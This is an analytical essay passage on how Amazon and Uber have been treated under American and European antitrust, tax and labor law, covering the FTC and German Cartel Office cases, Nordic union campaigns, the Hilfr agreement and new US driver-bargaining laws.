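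There are serious arguments for the American standard. Lower prices are a certain benefit today, especially to poor households, while a future monopoly price is a prediction. A court that mistakes hard competition for predation makes shoppers pay more and deters other companies from cutting prices. The International Center for Law & Economics makes this case against importing European theories of harm, which it says would produce "costly false positives" and discourage innovation. A narrow standard also makes it harder for established businesses, such as German taxi companies protecting their fares, to use the law against a cheaper rival.

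These arguments justify caution more than they justify every part of *Brooke Group*. A court could keep consumer welfare as its goal and still drop the requirement to prove recoupment. Wansley and Weinstein prefer that change, but they also offer a smaller one, which would let a plaintiff meet the requirement by showing that investors bought shares believing the company would recoup its losses.

### Large retailers before Amazon

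Thelen's *Attention, Shoppers!* suggests that Bork's standard does not explain Amazon's legal advantage, because most earlier retailers did not have a harder time. In the late nineteenth century, producers and consumers were trying out cooperatives as another way to distribute goods. Thelen told MIT News that antitrust law was "very forbearing" toward large corporations but punished looser arrangements such as cooperatives, which gave the mail-order houses a real boost. Sears also relied on the post office to deliver its goods and to handle payments from customers without bank accounts. Amazon later became a huge customer of the same postal service and got very low rates.

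Small shopkeepers fought back against chain stores during the Depression, when the country had about 130,000 of them. Many states taxed chains, and in 1936 Congress restricted the discounts that suppliers could give to large buyers. In the 1940s the federal government won a criminal antitrust case against A&P, the largest grocery chain. These measures interrupted the law's favor toward large retailers, and Bork's standard helped to end the last of these interruptions. Discounters also avoided unfavorable laws by choosing states with more favorable ones, and sometimes they broke the rules, as Uber did much later.

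The platform model's low prices, cheap labor, pressure on suppliers and search for lenient jurisdictions are therefore old. In her interview with the Ciampi Institute, Thelen says the new parts are Amazon's use of data, its position between buyers and outside sellers, and financial markets that tolerated years of losses. That tolerance seems the least important of these for Amazon, which stopped making losses in 2003. Its position as an intermediary matters more, and most of the current legal cases concern that position.

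Thelen also describes a trap that the 2019 article only partly anticipates. About three-quarters of American retail workers earn low wages, so they need cheap shops. The consumers in the investor-consumer alliance are often the same workers who lose from it, which makes them hard to organize against low prices.

### What European law forbids

Article 102 of the EU treaty and section 19 of Germany's competition act both prohibit a company from abusing a dominant position. European courts say a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to harm competition. If it sells below its average variable cost, meaning the costs that rise with each unit sold, courts presume an abuse. If its price covers those costs but not its total costs, they look for a plan to eliminate a competitor. Neither case requires proof that the company could recoup its losses. A dominant company can also break European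 law by charging unfairly high prices, which American antitrust law generally allows.

German law goes further and limits sales below cost by companies that are powerful only in relation to smaller competitors. In 2000 the Federal Cartel Office ordered Walmart and two German discounters to stop selling staples such as milk below cost. The order meant higher prices for shoppers in order to help small grocers survive, which is the kind of result Bork's followers oppose.

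Daniel Gifford and Robert Kudrle, on whom Rahman and Thelen rely, compare American and European competition law in *The Atlantic Divide in Antitrust* (2015). They trace the differences partly to two ideas of competition. American law tends to treat it as a process that produces efficiency, while European law gives more weight to rivalry itself and to the businesses taking part. European law didn't stop Amazon from becoming the largest online retailer in Germany, but it did change some of Amazon's terms. Amazon long barred outside sellers from offering lower prices on other sites. It dropped that rule in the EU in 2013, after German and British investigations, and in the United States only in 2019.

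### The cases against Amazon in 2026

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by then led by Khan, sued Amazon in September 2023 together with 17 states. The lawsuit is about prices that are too high, rather than the overly low prices that Khan's article had emphasized. The FTC alleges that Amazon punishes sellers who charge less elsewhere, by hiding their offers or removing the button that lets a shopper buy with one click. It also says that sellers must in practice buy Amazon's delivery service to qualify for Prime, its membership program. In the FTC's view, sellers pass these fees on to shoppers and, because they dare not charge less on other sites, raise their prices there too. Amazon replies that it is merely declining to promote bad deals.

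The FTC's case continued after the change of administration in 2025. On October 16, 2026, Amazon asked the court to dismiss part of it, according to Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign letter that supports the suit. A judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury from March 29, 2027, according to Rhodes (2026) in *Price Fixing*. That date could slip because a California judge has called a January start for that state's case unrealistic, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether the federal trial must move too. Sellers say that Amazon's fees and policies have worsened since the FTC sued, Knox (2026) reports in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*.

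Shoppers are also suing Amazon, claiming that its pricing policies made goods more expensive on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces. A federal judge in Seattle has partly allowed their class action, according to Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*. In a separate case, the FTC and a bipartisan group of 22 states accuse Amazon of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Defenders of the consumer welfare standard can fairly cite the main FTC case as evidence that existing law applies to platforms. But the FTC brought that case only after Amazon had become dominant and, if the FTC is right, had begun to cost shoppers money.

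Germany added section 19a to its competition act in 2021. It lets the Cartel Office designate companies as having "paramount significance" across markets and then forbid particular practices without first proving dominance in each market. The office designated Amazon in 2022, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Amazon had been hiding or removing outside sellers' offers it considered too expensive on its German marketplace. In February 2026 the office prohibited Amazon from controlling these sellers' prices there, except in extreme cases such as price gouging, and ordered it to give up about €59 million in gains. The Federal Court of Justice will hear the dispute on January 26, 2027, according to Schebitz's *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon* (2026).

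The German and American authorities are challenging closely related practices for different reasons. In both countries, Amazon compares a seller's price with prices elsewhere and makes the offer less visible if the price looks too high. The FTC objects mainly because it believes shoppers end up paying more. The Cartel Office argues that Amazon competes with these sellers and so shouldn't control what they charge, even if it aims to lower prices. An American court would find the Cartel Office's argument hard to accept without evidence of harm to consumers.

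The EU's Digital Markets Act moves further from the American approach by setting rules in advance for large "gatekeepers". Amazon has had to comply since March 2024. It may not favor its own products in rankings, stop sellers from charging less elsewhere or use their private data to compete with them. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide sales. A similar American bill cleared a Senate committee in 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it.

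Since 2019, American authorities of both parties have come to pursue Amazon as actively as European ones do. But the legal difference that Rahman and Thelen described remains, and in some ways it has grown. More than three years after filing its case, the FTC still has to prove in court that a practice harms competition, while the European Commission can enforce a list of prohibitions that already applies.

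## Swedish and Danish unions, and the reforms the authors propose

Rahman and Thelen use Sweden and Denmark as examples of unions challenging a platform themselves. Unions had little to do with Uber's defeat in Germany, and public authorities brought most of the main cases against Amazon. The Swedish and Danish unions appealed to people as taxpayers, who may like cheap rides but also rely on a welfare state funded by taxes.

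### The Swedish dispute over unpaid tax

Long before Uber existed, a Swedish law that took effect in July 1990 removed the limits on taxi numbers, let companies compete on price and allowed freelancing. Thelen describes the franchise system that followed, in which a taxi operator controls the brand, the fares and the bookings. Separate taxi companies run the cars, employ the drivers and pay the operator a monthly fee per car plus a share of each fare. Swedish officials saw Uber as one more operator. Licensed drivers were often happy to switch to it, because it charged no monthly fee and said it took 20 percent of a fare, while other operators took 35.

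The drivers' employment status mattered less than in the United States. Swedish operators had never employed drivers, and most social benefits go to everyone, with or without an employer. But taxes pay for those benefits, and Uber's payment system hid drivers' income from the tax agency. Most taxi drivers were employees whose companies withheld their tax, and the taximeter recorded each fare. An Uber passenger paid Uber, which sent 80 percent of the fare to the driver from the Netherlands, and the Swedish authorities had no record of the transfer. Uber cars still had to carry taximeters, but drivers typically set them to 90 kronor however long the trip was, so a 300-kronor ride could be officially recorded as 90.

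Taxi companies saw the unpaid tax as a hidden subsidy to a competitor. Unions worried about funding for the welfare state and about what they called fake self-employment. Tax authorities appear in 28 percent of the Swedish articles in Thelen's newspaper dataset, but are not among the five most-mentioned groups in the American or German articles. Unions appear in only 8 percent of the Swedish articles, so they were part of a broad coalition but probably didn't lead it. After undercover operations led to the conviction of 21 drivers, politicians on the right and the left said that Uber's drivers had to pay tax like everyone else.

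Sweden changed its rules without expelling Uber. The company closed UberPop in May 2016 but kept running its service with licensed drivers. The government first made all drivers regularly hand over their taximeter data. A commission then proposed letting app-based taxis replace the meter with equipment that reports trips to the authorities, and Swedish law has allowed this since 2021. The commission made no proposals on employment status.

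Rahman and Thelen also discuss a more ambitious plan from Unionen, a large Swedish white-collar union, to turn collective agreements into code that platforms could build into their software. If the agreed minimum were 150 kronor an hour, for example, the software would block a job posting that offered 140. Nobody would need to inspect thousands of scattered workplaces, and a new platform could adopt the terms without long negotiations. Adoption would still have been voluntary, however, and the plan appears to have remained a proposal. In 2021, the food-delivery company Foodora signed a conventional collective agreement with the Swedish transport workers' union.

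### Uber's exit from Denmark and its return

Uber started in Copenhagen in 2014 with unlicensed drivers, in a market that still limited taxi permits. 3F, Denmark's largest union, campaigned against it by appealing to Danes as taxpayers, who would have to cover any tax Uber's drivers didn't pay. A new taxi law in 2017 required fare meters and seat sensors, and Uber left the country. The head of 3F's transport section said this would help 6,000 taxi drivers keep making a living, according to Fortune's *New Regulations Prompt Uber to Exit Denmark* (2017). 3F was also defending its members' jobs, much as German taxi owners defended their permits, and the tax argument helped it reach a wider audience.

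The same law phased out the cap on permits, which later made it easier for Uber to come back. Uber returned in 2025 through Drivr, a Danish taxi company that supplies licensed cars and drivers under the existing rules, according to The Local's *Uber set for Danish return after seven years away*. That May, Uber (2025) announced that it was buying Dantaxi, the country's largest taxi company, and that the deal would give it more than 3,500 drivers in 75 of Denmark's 98 municipalities. Uber has since launched food delivery in Denmark, according to B.T.'s *Uber har vokseværk og køber udbringningsselskab for milliarder* (2026).

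The Danish Competition Council approved the purchase in August 2026 on condition that Uber sell one of Dantaxi's two dispatch centers, along with its brand, its app bookings and contracts covering many of its taxis. According to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Uber is required to divest a significant part of Dantaxi* (2026), Uber's arrival through Drivr had livened up a static market, but buying Dantaxi threatened to raise fares and worsen terms for taxi owners. The case shows that a rich platform can buy a rival that might have limited its power, though it cannot buy a union.

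### The agreement with Hilfr

3F took a friendlier approach to Hilfr, a small Danish platform that connects cleaners with private households. Ilsøe and Bjerre report in *Collective bargaining on Danish cleaning platforms* that Hilfr asked for the negotiations, hoping to stand out from its competitors, and that 3F hesitated at first. The agreement took effect in August 2018 and was among the first in the world between a union and a labor platform. 3F's president called it a landmark in *Historic agreement digital platform concludes collective agreement* (2018), an announcement by FH, Denmark's trade union confederation.

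Cleaners began as freelancers and became employees, called "Super Hilfrs", after 100 hours of work unless they objected. Freelancers typically earned 130 kroner an hour plus a 20-kroner supplement. Super Hilfrs earned at least 141 kroner an hour, with an 8 percent pension contribution, holiday entitlements and sick pay. Hilfr had to give two weeks' notice before deleting a worker's profile, as with a dismissal. By early 2019 Super Hilfrs were doing more than a third of the jobs, many of them at rates above the minimum. Customers seemed to like the agreement too, partly because it made a tax deduction for household cleaning easier to claim.

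Hilfr's software also blocked any rate below the minimum, which is close to what Unionen had in mind. In 2020 the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority objected that the freelancers were probably businesses and that their common minimum might be an illegal price floor (*Commitment decision on the use of a minimum hourly fee*, 2020). Hilfr dropped the freelancers' minimum and agreed to make Super Hilfrs employees under competition law, by directing their work and bearing its financial risk. The labor lawyer Countouris called the ruling misguided in *Collective-bargaining rights for platform workers* (2020). In 2022 the European Commission moved closer to the critics' view with guidelines that exempt many collective agreements for self-employed platform workers from EU competition rules.

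The agreement survived and was strengthened. Since 2024 all of Hilfr's workers have been employees, with a minimum wage of 175 kroner an hour and a 12 percent pension contribution. Hilfr is legally responsible as an employer for decisions its algorithms make, so workers can challenge those decisions in the labor courts. 3F may also link from the platform to an online union club that Hilfr cannot enter. But Ilsøe and Bjerre put the workforce at only 40 to 70 people, few of them union members. Bjerre and Ilsøe (2025) report in *Hilfr and other platforms for cleaning in private homes* that Hilfr's managers regard undeclared cleaning as their main competition. Hilfr's experience strongly suggests that a platform can operate under a union agreement, but it offers little evidence that such a platform will grow.

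### Why "coordinated" explains too little

Sweden, Denmark and Germany are all coordinated market economies, yet Uber stayed in Sweden, left Denmark for eight years and remained in Germany only in a much reduced form.

| | Taxi market when Uber arrived | Main complaint | First result | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Permits capped in most large cities | Unfair competition, then drivers' status | Most cities and states allowed unlicensed drivers | Some states let drivers bargain as a group |
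| Germany | Permits capped | Unfair competition | Ban on UberPop in 2015 | Uber works through private-hire firms |
| Sweden | No cap since 1990 | Unpaid tax | UberPop closed in 2016, licensed service stayed | New equipment can replace the taximeter |
| Denmark | Permits capped | Unlicensed driving and unpaid tax | Uber left in 2017 | Uber returned in 2025 with licensed taxis |

Uber did better in Sweden than in Germany, even though a much larger share of Swedish workers belongs to a union, so union strength did not decide the outcome. Sweden and Denmark had similar unions and welfare states, and the tax argument worked in both, so the taxi market is a likelier reason for their different results. Swedish taxi companies had no cap to defend. But American taxi companies had one and still lost, so a closed market seems to have stopped Uber only where its defenders could act nationally.

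Thelen's 2018 study gives a subtler explanation than the joint article's contrast between America and Europe. She argues that each country's institutions made Uber a different problem, and that the problem determined who joined the fight. This explanation fits the cases better but is less useful for prediction, because it is hard to know beforehand which rule will cause trouble. The broad contrast still holds in one respect, since Uber had to give up unlicensed drivers in all three European countries, while in the United States they became its main business.

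### What Rahman and Thelen would change

The reforms in the 2019 article aim at each part of the investor-consumer alliance. The labor law proposals are the most specific, because Rahman and Thelen name rules that Congress could rewrite. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives independent contractors no right to form a union, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Transportation network company drivers* (2026) explains. Contractors who jointly demand higher pay also risk a lawsuit for price fixing. Rahman and Thelen want a broader definition of "employee", which would bring more workers under labor law and remove a cost advantage of avoiding it, but they don't draft a legal test.

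Rahman and Thelen also want unions to bargain by sector. When unions bargain company by company, a company that agrees to higher pay can lose business to one that doesn't. An industry-wide agreement puts every competitor under the same terms. It also helps workers who have no common workplace, such as drivers.

Ending the ban on secondary boycotts is the most precise proposal, since Congress would only have to repeal a provision it added in 1947. The ban stops a union from picketing one company to put pressure on another. Suppose a retailer hires a contractor to run its warehouse and sets a price that leaves little for wages. The warehouse workers may strike against the contractor, but the law limits how their union can pressure the retailer, which has the money. Lifting the ban would help these workers more than Uber's drivers, who already deal directly with the company that sets their pay.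 The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2020 and again in 2021 to lift the ban and widen the definition of an employee, but the Senate never passed it.

The proposal to change securities law is only a sketch, based on the idea that patient capital depends on legal rules as well as on investors' temperament. In 2012, for instance, Congress raised from 500 to 2,000 the number of shareholders a private company can usually have before it must publish its accounts, which helped companies such as Uber stay private through years of losses. A lower limit would expose such losses sooner, but it might favor companies that are already large and profitable.

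Rahman and Thelen would strengthen antitrust law so that companies could excuse less of their conduct by pointing to low prices. They would also require platforms to treat the businesses that use them fairly, a duty borrowed from railroad and utility regulation. A railroad could ruin a farmer by refusing his grain while carrying his neighbor's cheaply, and Amazon can do much the same to a seller through its search rankings. Rahman developed the principle in his earlier writing on infrastructure, and the EU's rules for digital "gatekeepers" now contain a detailed version.

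All of these reforms depend on political support, which Rahman and Thelen hope will come from new coalitions of consumers with workers or with producers, such as the small businesses that sell through Amazon. This is the least developed part of their program. The Nordic campaigns offer one model, but an appeal to taxpayers is harder to make in the United States, where many benefits come from employers. American unions have so far made more progress through deals with the platforms.

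### Driver unions in Massachusetts and California

Seattle tried to give drivers bargaining rights in 2015. A business group sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the city's law lacked the immunity from antitrust claims that states can give their own policies. Later campaigns therefore sought state laws instead.

Massachusetts voters approved a law in November 2024, with about 54 percent of the vote, that lets ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively. A union can represent all the state's ride-hailing drivers once a quarter of active drivers have signed up. Drivers vote on any agreement, a state official must approve it, and mediation and arbitration are available if talks fail. Massachusetts certified the country's first ride-hailing union under such a law in May 2026, and Illinois has passed a law of its own, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass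 Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026).

In California, Uber, Lyft and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) announced in August 2025 that they all supported a bargaining bill, and the governor also backed a cut in the insurance that ride companies must carry against accidents with uninsured and underinsured motorists, according to Proskauer's *Fast Tracking Union Representation* (2025). The bargaining law took effect in January 2026, according to CDF Labor Law's *New California Law Allows for Unionization of Certain Gig Independent Contractors* (2025). It calls for one agreement across the sector, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Transportation network company drivers* (2025).

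The state certified the SEIU-backed California Gig Workers Union on September 9, 2026. Leathley (2026) reports in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* that in late September the union was still planning to survey drivers before bargaining for a first contract. That contract may take a long time. Workers at Amazon and Starbucks still don't have one, as Kreidler (2026) notes in *CA Rideshare Drivers Are Set for Union Certification*. The union needed signatures from only 30 percent of active drivers, so it may represent many who never chose it, and some in San Diego don't support it, according to Aere (2026) in *California Uber, Lyft drivers set to form union*. Rideshare Drivers United, a rival group, argues in *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026) that real change will take much more than bargaining.

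These laws adopt bargaining by sector without the broader definition of an employee that Rahman and Thelen wanted to go with it. They also came from an alliance that Rahman and Thelen did not foresee in their 2019 article. The companies kept their drivers as contractors and got cheaper insurance, the union got members to represent, and a passenger hurt by an uninsured driver may now recover less. In September 2026 Uber was again working with American unions, this time because it needed its drivers' political support to slow the spread of driverless taxis such as Waymo's. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Ubers helomvändning* that Uber wants rules requiring platforms to use human drivers alongside driverless cars.

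### The European directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires member states to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. It also requires human oversight of automated management and bars platforms from dismissing workers by automated decision alone. Ilsøe and Bjerre trace parts of these rules to provisions of the first Hilfr agreement, including its notice period for deleting a profile.

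The European Commission had proposed a list of five signs of control, any two of which would have triggered the presumption of employment. Member states could not agree on a list, so the final text leaves the test to national law. A country can therefore write a presumption that covers most couriers or one that rarely applies. The deadline for national laws was December 2, 2026, so courts have had little time to show how much the presumption helps workers who claim it.

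### Higher prices and fewer flexible jobs

Critics usually object that all these rules will raise prices for customers and cost drivers work or the freedom to choose their hours. Suppose a ride costs $20, the driver gets $14, and a new agreement raises the driver's pay by 10 percent. If passengers pay the whole $1.40, the fare rises by 7 percent. If they take 1.5 percent fewer trips for each 1 percent increase in the fare, trips fall by 10.5 percent and drivers as a group earn slightly less than before. If the company pays half the increase, trips fall by only about 5 percent and drivers earn about 4 percent more. The result depends on how much of the raise comes out of the platform's profit, which is one reason to combine labor reform with stronger competition law.

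Real cases give the objection some support. Seattle set minimum pay for app-based delivery work in 2024, and the platforms added fees to customers' orders. The economists Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak found that pay per delivery rose, but tips fell and regular couriers got fewer orders, so their monthly earnings stayed about the same. After New York City set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers in 2019, Uber and Lyft began to lock some drivers out of their apps when demand was low. The city's pay formula made idle drivers expensive, so the companies had a reason to limit when drivers could work.

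Drivers do value that freedom. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Keith Chen and colleagues (2019) used Uber's records to estimate that drivers gain more than twice as much from choosing their own hours as they would from a less flexible arrangement. One of the researchers worked for Uber, but the finding agrees with what many drivers say. Drivers need not be contractors to have this freedom, because an employer can also let people choose when to work. According to the text in WageIndicator's *Collective Agreement Hilfr ApS 2024* (2024), Hilfr's cleaners are employees who decide when they work and can set their own pay above the agreed minimum. Such flexibility is easier for Hilfr to offer than for Uber, because cleaners are paid for booked hours, while drivers spend much of the day waiting for passengers.
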